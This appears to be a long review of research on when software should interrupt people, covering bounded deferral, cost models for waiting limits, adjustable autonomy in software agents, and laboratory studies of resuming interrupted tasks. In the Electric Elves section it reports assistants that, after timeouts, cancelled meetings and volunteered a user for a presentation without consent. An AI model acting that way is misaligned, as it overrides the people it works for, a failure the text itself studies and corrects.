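An alert that isn't worth sending now may be worth sending in two minutes. Under bounded deferral, a program holds a message until the person is free or a time limit runs out. Horvitz and colleagues applied this to small devices, which used their own sensors to look for a good moment before each message's deadline.

The method is useful only if busy people soon become free. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, looked for evidence of this in three sets of data. For the smallest set, two office workers watched recordings of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have been costly. The program manager's high-cost periods lasted 21 seconds on average, and the software developer's lasted 202 seconds.

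For a larger sample, Horvitz and colleagues used logs from 113 Microsoft employees who already had a tool that routed their phone calls. The employees had set their own rules for when they were busy, based on which program was active and whether there was conversation near the computer. Between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. on three working days, the logs recorded 4,803 busy spells, lasting 43 seconds on average. The great majority ended within one or two minutes.

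The average wait for a message would be somewhat longer than this suggests, because a message that arrives at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long spell than a short one. Horvitz and colleagues estimate the wait for the two office workers as about half the length of an average spell, which gives 11 and 101 seconds. They also treat the lengths of the 4,803 spells as an upper bound on the waits, since a message can arrive partway through a spell. But the average wait is the square of the mean spell length plus the square of the standard deviation, divided by twice the mean. The standard deviation in the large sample was about 52 seconds, so the average wait is about 53 seconds, longer than the average spell but still short enough for most e-mail.

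A more serious doubt is whether the "busy" spells were measured correctly. When the rules depend on the active program, a glance at another window can end a spell, so many of the 43-second spells may have been parts of longer stretches of work. An alert that arrives during such a glance may still disrupt the work.

The third set of data came from two people's e-mail over one working week. Horvitz and colleagues compared the arrival times with logs of when each person was busy and counted the alerts that different time limits would have let through. A four-minute limit would have reduced the number of alerts during busy periods from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. For the second person, keeping every alert out of busy periods would have taken a limit of a little over one minute for high-urgency messages, about three minutes for medium urgency and four for low. These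 limits do not minimize total cost, because the comparison left out the cost of delaying messages. The results were calculated from logs, and neither person had worked under the policy.

### Calculating the best limit

How long a message should wait depends on how much harm the delay does and how soon the person is likely to become free. The derivation below uses simple assumptions and invented numbers, and does not come from the papers on bounded deferral.

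A message arrives while she is busy. Each minute it waits costs her c dollars. Interrupting her costs K dollars while she is busy and nothing once she is free. The program sets a limit of T minutes. If S(t) is the probability that she is still busy after t minutes, the expected cost of the limit is

W(T) = c × ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt + K × S(T)

The integral is the expected wait in minutes. The last term is the cost of interrupting her multiplied by the probability that the program has to. Now let h(t) be the chance per minute that she becomes free at time t, given that she has been busy until then. Differentiating gives

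W′(T) = S(T) × (c − K × h(T))

Another minute of waiting costs c and saves K with probability of roughly h(T), so a longer limit lowers the cost when h(T) is above c/K and raises it when h(T) is below c/K.

If h is the same every minute, waiting is either always worth another minute or never worth one. The best policy is then to interrupt her at once or to wait until she is free, however long that takes. If m is the average time until she is free, h is 1/m and the expected cost becomes

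W(T) = cm + (K − cm) × e^(−T/m)

This cost is K if the program doesn't wait and approaches cm as the limit grows, so any other limit gives a cost between K and cm.

Suppose an interruption costs $2 (K) and the person becomes free after 3 minutes on average, so h is one third per minute. If waiting costs $0.50 a minute (c), c/K is 0.25, which is less than h, and the program should wait until she is free. That costs $1.50 on average, compared with $2 for interrupting immediately and about $1.68 for waiting up to three minutes and then interrupting. If waiting costs $1 a minute, c/K is 0.5, which is more than h, and the program should interrupt immediately, because waiting until she is free would cost $3 on average. Interrupting immediately becomes the better choice when waiting costs more than about 67 cents a minute.

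A finite waiting limit above zero is best when the chance per minute that she becomes free starts above c/K and falls below it over time. The program should then interrupt when the chance reaches c/K. The chance can fall this way if some busy spells are much longer than others. Suppose half of them last one minute on average and the other half last five, so that the overall average is still three. The longer she stays busy, the more likely she is to be in one of the long spells, and the chance per minute that she becomes free falls from 0.6 toward 0.2.

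| Cost of waiting | Interrupt at once | Best limit | Cost with that limit | Wait until free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 a minute | $2.00 | 3.4 minutes | $1.40 | $1.50 |
| $1 a minute | $2.00 | 38 seconds | $1.94 | $3.00 |

The right limit saves only 6 to 10 cents over the better of the two extremes, while the wrong extreme can cost a dollar. In practice, a limit may be more useful as a safeguard against a faulty sensor that might never register that she is free.

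The 113 employees' logs give some support to the idea that a busy spell becomes less likely to end the longer it lasts. If the chance of ending were constant, the standard deviation of the spells' lengths would equal their average, but it was about 20 per cent larger. Combining people with different habits could produce the same pattern even if each person's chance were constant.

If her chance of becoming free falls the longer she is busy, the program also has to consider how long she has already been busy. Suppose waiting costs $0.50 a minute and she has been busy for ten minutes when the message arrives. If interrupting her still costs $2, her chance of becoming free is already below c/K, so the program should interrupt her at once. The program would then be interrupting the person who has worked longest without a break. If ten minutes of concentration have raised the cost to $3, the program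 should wait, because the average wait of about five minutes costs only $2.50.

### Delay costs that change

Few messages lose value at a constant rate. Horvitz and colleagues observe that a message about a meeting usually loses value more slowly once the meeting is over, since there is little left to do about it. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) allows the loss to follow any curve. The best policy is still either to alert the user at once, to wait up to some limit for the user to be free, or to wait until the user is free, however long that takes.

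They study the case in which the chance of becoming free is constant and the loss follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. A limit on the wait can be best even though the chance of becoming free never falls. Suppose a message arrives at 2:40 saying that her three o'clock meeting has moved to another building, and she will set off at 2:50. Waiting does no harm until 2:50, but after that she will walk to the wrong building. The program should therefore wait for her to become free, and interrupt her just before she leaves if she hasn't. If she becomes free after three minutes on average, it will have to interrupt her only about 4 per cent of the time.

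Their short procedure for these curves should always include a comparison of the loss from waiting with the loss from an immediate alert. As it stands, if the rate of loss crosses the critical level fewer than two times, the program waits until the person is free. But some messages lose value fastest at the start, such as one about an auction that closes in a minute, and alerting the person at once may then be better.

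### Waiting for an answer

An agent that has asked a question also has to decide how long to wait. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes plans for this, called transfer-of-control strategies. One strategy is to ask the user, wait five minutes and then decide without her. A strategy can also pass the decision to someone else, or gain time by changing the arrangements, for instance by postponing a meeting.

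The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to answer, what the wait costs everyone involved, and the price of changing the arrangements. For an agent that asks and then acts at time T, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_user − W(t)) dt + (1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt) × (Q_agent − W(T))

P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, the Qs are the expected quality of the user's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is here the cost of having waited until t. The first term covers cases where the user answers in time, and the second covers cases where she doesn't.

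The reasoning about busy people also applies to an agent waiting for an answer. Each additional minute of waiting has a cost and some probability of bringing an answer. If the answer comes, the gain is the difference in quality between the user's decision and the agent's, which takes the place of the interruption cost K. Scerri and colleagues find that an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the user indefinitely if the cost of waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant. A deadline makes sense if the cost accelerates or an answer becomes less likely.

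Suppose her decision would be worth $10 more than the agent's guess. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation. At that rate, each minute of waiting is worth about $2. If her colleagues' waiting costs 25 cents a minute at first and that rate doubles every five minutes, it reaches $2 after 15 minutes, and the agent should then decide for itself. On a handheld computer, users took an hour on average, so a minute of waiting is worth only about 17 cents, which is less than the initial 25-cent cost, and the agent should not ask at all.

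Postponing the meeting helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very high nor very low, because a user who nearly always answers quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who hardly ever answers won't use it.

If an agent has asked for approval to buy a ticket and gets no reply by the deadline, it cannot buy the ticket, because silence counts as a refusal. It can ask someone else with the authority to approve the purchase, hold the fare if the airline allows it, or let the offer lapse.

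### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed these strategies after an earlier approach failed in Electric Elves, a set of software assistants used in their own office at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Before a meeting, Friday had to judge whether its user would arrive on time, and it could ask her, postpone the meeting or tell the others that she was not coming.

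The first version learned rules from users' past answers, including rules for when to ask. If a rule told it to ask, Friday waited for a reply indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted without an answer. The results included these failures:

- Friday cancelled one user's meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
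- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when a user did not reply within five minutes.
- It postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- It volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give, after another time limit had run out.

The same five minutes applied to every decision. According to the model, this works when the agent decides about as well as the user, but fails badly when the user's decision is ten times as good. The 50 postponements were a different mistake, because Friday chose each delay separately and never evaluated one long delay.

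The replacement planned sequences of actions using a Markov decision process, which weighs the probable later results of each step. Wrongly cancelling a meeting now carried a large penalty, and no meeting could be postponed more than three times. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding without her scored 14.8 in the model, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking and then acting scored 41.9. When she was away from the department and had only a passive part in a large meeting, asking first scored no better than acting alone.

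Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without asking. None of the earlier failures happened again, and the remaining errors were mostly questions that came a few minutes too early. The evidence is limited because the users belonged to the group that had built the system and were comparing it with a version that had failed badly. *Electric Elves* (2008), a later account of the project, lists privacy and social norms among the problems its developers had not expected.

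Scerri and colleagues also varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. As the penalty increased, the number rose at first and then fell. When the penalty was low, a wrong guess did little harm, so Friday decided alone. It also decided alone when the penalty was very high, because a slow reply would have done too much harm. A more important decision is therefore not always a better reason to ask, if its importance also makes delay more harmful.

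The elaborate planner was not always necessary. For choosing who would present at research meetings, the costs and the pattern of replies hardly changed from week to week. A three-line program that waited for the group leader before deciding closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the planner.

### People who adapt to the policy

All these models treat the person's habits as fixed, but people change their habits in response to the software. Some Electric Elves users began arriving at meetings a minute or two early, in case their assistant decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The developers had estimated the harm of keeping colleagues waiting, but their model left out the time users spent arriving early.

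The inspection interval has a similar problem. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off their e-mail alerts for a week, some checked their e-mail more often and others less. A program that estimates how often people check while alerts are on may therefore be wrong about how often they would check without them. Someone who used to look every 10 minutes may come to rely on alerts and look only every 40. In the earlier example, this would raise the value of the same alert from $0.50 to $2.00, and the program would count her longer interval as a need for alerts, although the alerts had caused it.

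Iqbal and Horvitz also found that only about a quarter of alerts led people to switch to their e-mail immediately. The formula for an alert's value assumes that the user deals with the message when the alert arrives. If she only notes the sender and goes back to work, a message that needs action keeps losing value, although knowing that nothing urgent has come may be useful in itself. A program could correct for both effects by withholding some alerts at random and comparing how soon she reads messages with and without alerts.

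## Laboratory experiments on losing and regaining the thread of a task

Psychologists have measured part of the interruption cost that the decision models have to assume. They interrupt people during a task with a different one, then time how long they take to resume the first. The experiments also test theories of why people lose the thread, and those theories point to features of an interruption that a designer can change.

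### How people remember what they were doing

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, proposed that people hold their goals in ordinary memory, where goals fade and interfere with one another. Early computer models of problem solving had instead kept a person's goals in a stack. A new goal went on top, and once the person had achieved it, the goal underneath was available again, intact. If memory worked like this, nobody would need to search for the thread after an interruption. Altmann and Trafton argued that the stack had begun as a simplifying assumption and that psychologists had come to mistake it for a finding.

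A goal here is an intention to do something, such as moving a sentence to the next paragraph. Each goal has an activation, a number for how readily memory returns it, and the most active goal at any moment directs what the person does. Their formula for activation is

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and T is the time since she formed it, in seconds. Altmann and Trafton assume that someone who does nothing else can call a goal to mind about ten times a second.

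If a writer concentrates on a goal for two seconds, n is 20 and T is 2, so activation is about 2.65. If an alert then takes all her attention, n stays at 20 while T keeps growing. Activation falls to 1.96 after 6 seconds away, 1.50 after 18 seconds and 1.26 after 30 seconds. Because activation depends on the square root of T, calling the goal to mind twice as many times makes up for a fourfold increase in T.

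Whether 1.26 is enough depends on the competition, which the model describes with three constraints.

The interference level is the average activation of the strongest competing goal, usually one left over from earlier work. A goal with activation above this level will probably direct what the person does next. Activation also fluctuates at random, so a competing goal is sometimes more active than the right one. The model therefore predicts that people will sometimes pick up the wrong goal after an interruption, and will do so more often the further the right one has faded.

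Under the strengthening constraint, a person has to call a new goal to mind repeatedly, for a second or two, to raise it above the interference level. Spending much longer backfires, because a goal that is still strong after she has finished with it interferes with the next one. This leads to the prediction that a short warning before an interruption will help, because she can use it to strengthen the goal she is about to leave.

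Under the priming constraint, a person needs a cue to resume a suspended goal, because the interrupting task is fresher in memory when the interruption ends. A cue is something linked to the goal that adds to the goal's activation when the person notices it. The link forms only if the person has the cue and the goal in mind at the same moment, so the cue must be present both when they leave the task and when they return. A cue works best if it is linked to few other goals, so a half-typed sentence is a better cue than a list of twenty equally familiar open files.

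Altmann and Trafton tested the model against existing data on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a pile of disks from one peg to another and must repeatedly set aside a larger goal to clear smaller disks out of the way. The simulation matched how long people took and what mistakes they made. But the puzzle involves only the solver's own goals, so the predictions about phone calls and alerts had to be tested in separate experiments.

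### Eight seconds' notice

Trafton and colleagues tested the value of a warning before an interruption on 17 employees of the Naval Research Laboratory. The participants planned simulated missions, dividing a limited supply of tanks, fuel and munitions among targets. In each of three 20-minute sessions, the software interrupted them ten times and made them spend about 30 seconds classifying objects on a radar-like display as hostile or neutral. Before each interruption, eight participants saw a pair of eyes flash in a corner of the screen, and for eight seconds they could look at their work but not change it. The other nine went straight to the radar task. All participants talked aloud throughout.

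People who got a warning used it to prepare, although nobody had told them to. They made preparatory remarks before or during an average of 13.5 of their 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the group without a warning. About 62 per cent of these remarks were about what to do next, such as cutting a tank's munitions to get under its weight limit, and the rest were about what they had just been doing. In 79 per cent of cases, the remarks referred to something visible on the screen.

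In the first session, the warned group also resumed faster, after adjusting for each person's normal pace. By the second session there was no reliable difference, because the other group had learned to recover more quickly. By the third, the extra delay after an interruption averaged slightly over a second. The groups, of eight and nine people, were too small to rule out a lasting benefit from the warning. But even at its best, the warning took eight seconds and saved only about four afterwards. Trafton and colleagues suggest that a warning of one or two seconds might work as well, which fits the model's estimate of how long it takes to encode a goal.

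The form of the warning also matters. In pilot studies, a countdown timer could hold people's attention for the whole interval before the interruption, possibly leaving less for preparation.

Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, then asked whether people use the warning to pick up cues. They gave the same planning task to 96 undergraduates in four experiments, with warnings of two, four, six and eight seconds. The planning screen stayed visible during the warning for half the participants and went blank for the other half. People took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first move after an interruption, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions.

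Keeping the screen visible made no difference with the two-second and four-second warnings. It reliably shortened the resumption lag with the eight-second warning, and the effect with the six-second warning fell just short of statistical significance. People who could see their work resumed no faster after a long warning than after a short one. The difference arose because people who had stared at a blank screen for eight seconds resumed more slowly, perhaps from boredom and mind-wandering. These results fit poorly with one possible explanation, that people need six to eight seconds to find and memorize good cues. An analysis of all four experiments together found only a marginal benefit from the visible screen and no reliable sign that the benefit depended on the length of the warning.

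### What the person comes back to

Clearer evidence about cues came from a simpler puzzle in Hodgetts and Jones, *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption* (2006). Students at Cardiff University solved the Tower of London, rearranging five coloured disks on three pegs to match a pattern. They planned the six moves in advance. On some trials, after the third move, they filled in a checklist about how happy or tense they felt, which took about six seconds. The researchers then measured how long they took to complete the fourth move.

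In one experiment, 24 students met the checklist in three forms:

| What happened after the third move | Seconds to complete the fourth |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 3.50 |
| Checklist in a corner, puzzle still visible | 4.91 |
| Two-second pause, then checklist over the whole screen | 4.81 |
| Checklist over the whole screen at once | 6.65 |

The pause shortened recovery by 1.8 seconds but lasted two seconds, so it saved no time overall. The corner window gave almost the same benefit without a pause. A program that has to interrupt someone can get most of the benefit of a warning by not covering her work.

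These results are evidence against a rival model by Anderson and Douglass (2001), in which goals also fade but people rarely prepare, because they can usually work out a forgotten goal from what is in front of them. Under that model, a two-second pause should have made no difference.

Other experiments changed the puzzle while participants were filling in the checklist. When 26 students returned to find the disks' colours swapped, they took 5.69 seconds instead of 4.83, although the layout and the correct move were the same. With another 26 students, changing the colour of the pegs had no effect (5.68 seconds against 5.72 with no change), while changing the disks raised the time to 6.62 seconds. The delay therefore came from losing the feature that people had used to plan the next move, rather than from just any change to the screen.

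A final experiment with 40 students combined the two manipulations. A three-second pause before the checklist helped people resume faster only if the disks kept their colours, as the priming constraint predicts, because people cannot use a cue that has gone. Hodgetts and Jones acknowledge that people may instead have checked the recoloured puzzle against the target pattern before moving. In that case they would have been working out the move afresh, as Anderson and Douglass suppose, and the new colours would have slowed them down.

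A program that interrupts someone should keep the screen unchanged until they return to their task. An AI agent that keeps editing a document while its user answers a question about it could easily delete the words that would have reminded her where she was.

### Longer and harder interruptions

If goals fade, a longer interruption should leave a longer resumption lag. Hodgetts and Jones, *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (2006), tested this by interrupting 20 students with either one six-second mood checklist or three in a row, lasting 18 seconds. Students took about 4.9 seconds to make their next move after the short interruption and 6.1 after the long one, compared with 2.65 when they were not interrupted. The longer delay seems to come from the time away from the puzzle rather than the extra work of three checklists, because in an unpublished experiment in the same laboratory,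 people who filled in one, two or three checklists within 12 seconds all resumed equally fast. Telling people in advance how long they would be away did not make them prepare for longer.

Earlier researchers had found no effect of an interruption's length. In experiments by Gillie and Broadbent (1989), players of a computer game did no worse after being interrupted by 30 seconds of simple arithmetic, or even by almost three minutes of it. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, give two reasons why an effect might not have shown up. Gillie and Broadbent measured overall speed and errors, which can hide a delay of a second or two in resuming, especially if people then work faster to compensate. Forgetting also slows down with time, so after 30 seconds a goal may have faded almost as far as it ever will.

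The formula does not support that second reason very well. For the writer who concentrated on her goal for two seconds, the goal's activation drops by 0.46 between 6 and 18 seconds but by 0.83 between 30 seconds and 2 minutes 45 seconds. She forgets more slowly as time goes on, but the second interval is much longer. If the cost does level off, a more likely cause is that people stop trying to remember a faded goal and reconstruct it from the screen, which takes about as long whether they have been away for one minute or ten.

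Monk and colleagues had people program a video recorder while software repeatedly switched them to another task for up to a minute at a time, and measured the resumption lag directly. The lag was longer after longer interruptions and after more demanding ones. The two factors also interacted, which Monk and colleagues take as evidence that people rehearse a suspended goal when the interruption leaves them spare mental capacity.

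Hodgetts and Jones had found a strong effect of the interruption's difficulty in a version of their puzzle that hid the target pattern once planning was over, so participants had to rely on memory. All the interruptions lasted nine seconds. The next move took 1.99 seconds with no interruption, 2.84 seconds after a blank screen with a message to wait, 5.17 seconds after a series of easy sums such as 2 + 3, and 6.80 seconds after one hard sum such as 27 + 38.

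*Does the Difficulty of an Interruption Affect our Ability to Resume?* (Cades, Boehm Davis and colleagues, 2007) raises the possibility that difficulty matters only because hard work stops people from rehearsing. Hodgetts and Jones doubted that people rehearsed much, since those who faced a blank screen for nine seconds could have rehearsed freely and still lost almost a second. But people who had sums to do lost more than three seconds, so rehearsal could still have helped a good deal.

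This means that a system's request to compare two fares should delay the user's return to her work more than a simple notice that holds her attention for just as long. Her answer may also be worse. In another of these experiments, students took longer to do sums when they had a half-finished puzzle to keep in mind than when they did the sums between puzzles. They also made more errors on the hard sums (10 versus 4), but this small difference could be chance.

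### Resuming at the wrong step

Interruptions slowed people down on these puzzles but caused hardly any additional errors, probably because the puzzles were easy and the disks showed how far the person had got. Many real procedures don't show this. A pilot who resumes a pre-take-off checklist one item too late may never notice the skipped item, and Monk and colleagues note that American accident investigators have attributed several plane crashes partly to interruptions of these checks.

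Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick studied this kind of mistake in 2014, using a task in which people had to keep their place in a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions of only a few seconds made them more likely to resume at the wrong step. Under the memory-for-goals model, this may happen because the steps just before and after the right one are also familiar and recent, which raises the interference level, and because a cue for the whole procedure does not single out one step.

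In a task such as a payroll run, a wrong step can do far more harm than the delay. A program could reduce the risk by marking the last completed step, so that the person does not have to remember it.

### One place for unfinished results

Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn proposed a different bottleneck in 2015. In their account, the mind has a single store, known as the problem state, for the intermediate results of a task. Someone adding 27 and 38 in her head uses it to hold the 1 that she carries from the units. If an interrupting task also needs the store, the new contents push the old ones into ordinary memory, and she has to retrieve them before she can continue. This doesn't happen if either task can do without the store.

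The two accounts are partly complementary. Once an intermediate result is in ordinary memory, it can fade like any other item, so both predict that a long interruption will be costly when both tasks need the store. They differ about cases where only one task needs it:

| Interruption | Memory for goals | Single store |
|---|---|---|
| Long, but needs no intermediate results | Cost grows with length unless the person rehearses | Little cost, because the old contents stay in place |
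| Keeps the person fully occupied, but needs no intermediate results | Costly, because she cannot rehearse | Little cost |
| Comes when she has no intermediate result to hold | Some cost, because she still has to recall her next goal | Little cost |

The Cardiff experiments offer some evidence for each account, although Hodgetts and Jones did not design them to compare the two. One hard sum delayed the puzzle more than four easy sums did, even though both took about the same time and the easy sums gave people more separate goals to deal with. This fits the single-store account, because 27 + 38 needs a carry, whereas most people simply remember that 2 + 3 is 5. However, easy sums delayed people over two seconds longer than a blank screen did, and three mood checklists delayed them longer than one. Fading and interference explain these delays more easily, because neither task appears to need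 much intermediate storage. The single store, fading and interference probably all contribute to the delays.

Under both accounts, it is better to interrupt between two pieces of work, when a person has finished one goal and has no intermediate results to keep in mind. Experiments with ordinary computer tasks have tested whether software can find these breakpoints and how much waiting for them helps.

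### Why the resumption lag is not a switching cost

Discussions of interruptions often cite a separate body of research on task switching. In experiments like those of Rogers and Monsell (1995) and Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans (2001), people alternate between two quick tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd and whether a letter is a vowel. They respond more slowly just after a switch than when they repeat a task, a difference called the switching cost. Altmann and Trafton point out that each judgment takes a few hundred milliseconds and that the switching cost is a fraction of that.

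Resumption lags run to several seconds and measure how long a person takes to recover unfinished work after an interruption. In a task-switching experiment, by contrast, someone who has judged a digit has finished with it, so when she returns to digits, she needs to recall the rule but not where she left off.

Adding the two figures together would count the time needed to change tasks twice, because a resumption lag already includes it. Trafton and colleagues suggest that the delay of about one second that remained after practice in their experiment may be just this time, which preparation cannot remove. The resumption lag also includes the time that the next action would have taken anyway. Of the 3.8 seconds that Altmann and Trafton measured, 1.9 are ordinary working time, so the interruption added only the other 1.9.

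The delay from switching tasks and the delay from resuming an unfinished one need separate estimates, as one of the Cardiff experiments with 24 students shows. When sums interrupted a puzzle, hard ones delayed the next move more than easy ones did, because they made it harder to recover the unfinished plan. When the sums came between two puzzles, neither kind had a reliable effect on how long people took to plan the next one. A designer who relies on switching experiments will therefore greatly underestimate the delay for someone interrupted in the middle of a task, and one who assumes a full resumption lag for an alert between tasks will overestimate it.

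Even the resumption lag leaves out part of the disruption, because it ends at the first action. Monk (2004), in *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, found that people's work still suffered after that point. The lags also aren't comparable across laboratories. In the planning task the lag ended at the first click or key press, whereas in the Tower of London it ended when the person had chosen and placed a disk.

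### Short tasks and empty interruptions

At an extra 1.9 seconds each, fifty interruptions would add about a minute and a half to a person's day, which few office workers would find realistic. The participants in these experiments had to remember only the next move in a six-move puzzle or the fuel for one tank, and they could often read it off the screen again. A lawyer halfway through drafting a contract clause has to remember an argument, several exceptions and the wording of an earlier clause, and no experiment of this kind measures how long she needs to recall them. Field studies report much longer recovery times, partly because office workers often turn to other work before going back to the interrupted task.

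Some features of these experiments exaggerate the cost of interruption. In the planning task, the software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated the window that the person had been using, so that she could not use either as a reminder. An ordinary word processor leaves the cursor at the unfinished sentence. The software also started each interruption on a mouse click, to catch her while she was pursuing a goal. Most of the participants also could not choose when to switch, so they could not reach a stopping point first, as office workers tend to do.

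More important for the decision models, the interruptions were of no use to the people who received them. A mood checklist did not help anyone solve the puzzle, and the radar display had no bearing on the tanks. The experiments therefore measure the harm done by interruptions that have no benefit. Fluegel (2020) used a task closer to real work, in which students copied figures from patient charts into a database and were interrupted with tasks either relevant or irrelevant to the step they had left. But the relevant tasks counted as relevant because they helped students rehearse that step, not because they gave them information they needed.

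## Laboratory experiments on how and when software interrupts

In most of the memory experiments, the software took over the screen, and participants could not choose when. A designer can instead let the user postpone the interruption, make the software wait for a better moment, or limit interruptions to the user's current work. Researchers have tested each of these choices, mostly on students doing short computer tasks.

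### Four ways to deliver an interruption

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the example of an operator who steers a drone while eight software agents look for news that affects its mission. With immediate interruption, an agent that finds something stops her at once and makes her deal with it. With negotiated interruption, the agent announces that it has something, and she decides whether and when to look. With mediated interruption, a go-between program decides when the agents may interrupt her. With scheduled interruption, the agents may interrupt her only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

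McFarlane compared these methods with 36 people playing a video game that they could not pause. Diplomats jumped from an embassy, and the player moved stretcher-bearers left and right to bounce each one three times on the way to safety. In each 4.5-minute trial, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small matching tasks arrived, in which the player picked one of two figures by shape or by color. Each matching task hid the game completely while the diplomats kept falling.

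In the negotiated version, the screen flashed briefly when a matching task arrived, and the player pressed a key when she wanted to see it. In the mediated version, the program delivered matching tasks immediately if no more than one diplomat was in the air. Otherwise it held them until the queue grew too long. In the scheduled version, the waiting tasks appeared every 25 seconds.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
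|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Key presses per diplomat saved | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |
| Wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Matches left undone | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Delay from a match's arrival to its completion | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Time to complete a match once visible | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
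| Stray key presses | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |
| Switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Players' preference | Negotiated, mediated | Immediate, scheduled |

McFarlane concluded that negotiated interruption is the best method overall, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in promptness are critical. The conclusion is based on how each player's scores ranked under the four methods, so it shows the order of the methods but not how much they differed.

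Scheduled interruption probably did badly on the game because it batched the matching tasks. With 80 tasks in a trial, about seven were waiting at each 25-second mark, and the player had to finish them all before she could see the game again. A half-written report doesn't get worse while its writer is away, so the result is weak evidence about batching messages for office workers. It is more relevant to people who watch a changing situation, such as air traffic controllers, whose work McFarlane designed the game to resemble.

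The mediator did not reliably save more diplomats than immediate interruption did. It also had a flaw that McFarlane noticed only while watching people play. When a player returned from a series of matching tasks, the diplomats she had missed were gone and few were left in the air. The program therefore rated her workload as low and sent her more matching tasks. Software that estimates how busy people are from what they are getting done can make the same mistake with anyone who has fallen behind.

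Seventeen of the 36 participants preferred negotiated interruption, which let them control when they did the matching tasks, but nine ranked it third or last. Some players seemed able to picture the falling diplomats while the game was hidden, and they fitted single matching tasks into the gaps. Others let the tasks queue up until the game was quiet and then felt obliged to clear them all, although they could have stopped at any point. People tended to save the most diplomats with the method they liked best, but they stated their preferences after playing, so they may have liked that method because it had gone well.

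Negotiating also takes some effort. McFarlane cites research by Katz (1995) on telephone calls, in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption because deciding when to take it was more trouble than it was worth. He also cites Zijlstra and Roe (1999), who found that office workers dealt with phone calls immediately when there were few and negotiated when there were many.

### Predicting a good moment

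McFarlane's mediator could gauge how busy someone was by counting diplomats, but ordinary software has no such simple measure. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) tried to predict good moments to interrupt from the structure of the work. They showed 25 people screen recordings of three tasks and asked them to mark where one step ended and another began, first for large steps and then for small ones. Adamczyk and Bailey predicted that the best moment to interrupt would be at a boundary that most viewers had marked, when people should have little to keep in mind, and that the worst would be in the middle of a small step on which viewers disagreed.

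Sixteen other people then did the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarizing a short film clip, and searching a university website for a publication. An experimenter watched each person's screen from another computer and sent a full-screen pop-up at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, or a random one. The pop-up showed the opening of a news story and asked for the best headline. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after someone finished a correction, and the predicted worst was during one.

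People rated the worst moments as more annoying, frustrating and rushed than the best ones, and the software as less respectful of their work. Adamczyk and Bailey report that annoyance rose by 56 per cent from the best moment to the worst, but elsewhere they describe the same 56 per cent as a reduction from worst to best, which would mean that annoyance more than doubled from best to worst. The best moments had a smaller advantage over random ones, which was statistically reliable only for time pressure.

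Timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took or how long people took to return to them. The software recorded times only to the nearest second, and the differences in resumption lag in the memory experiments were often about a second.

The predictions were also easier to get right than they would be in an office. In two of the three tasks, the predicted best moment came just before the person saved the finished work, when little was left to resume. In the film task, the pop-up at the worst moment covered a clip that kept playing, so people missed part of what they had to summarize. Some turned the sound down while they answered. Part of the annoyance therefore came from missing the film, and pausing it might have made the interruption less annoying.

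### Between tasks or in the middle of them

*On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) reports a simpler comparison, with a larger group of 50 people. Each person did 18 short tasks, such as adding four numbers, answering questions about a passage or filling in a form, and most took about half a minute. Twelve times, a window appeared in which the person had to give a news summary a headline or decide whether to buy or sell a stock. The window appeared about halfway through a task for half the people and just after a task for the other half. Everyone did the same amount of work, so only the timing differed.

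People in the group interrupted mid-task took longer on interrupted tasks than on uninterrupted ones. The difference ranged from 3 per cent for filling in a form to 27 per cent for counting words, and it tended to be larger for harder tasks. In the other group, the windows caused no reliable delay. But the two groups did not differ reliably in total time on the tasks.

The group interrupted mid-task made about two errors in every ten tasks, while the other group made one, but its errors were no more common on the interrupted tasks than on the others. Bailey and Konstan suggest that people who expected an interruption at any moment kept part of their attention in reserve for it. They may instead have hurried, which would also help explain why they did not take longer overall. Similarly, players in McFarlane's game planned their moves calmly when nothing could interrupt them, but began to move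 the stretcher-bearers as early as possible once interruptions could occur.

People interrupted mid-task also felt worse. They rated the annoyance of the interruptions at 11.4 on a scale from 1 to 25, compared with 7.3 in the other group. Their scores on a standard anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 20 to 80, rose by about 12 points during the session, compared with about 6 for the others. They also rated the news and stock questions themselves as more annoying, although both groups answered the same ones.

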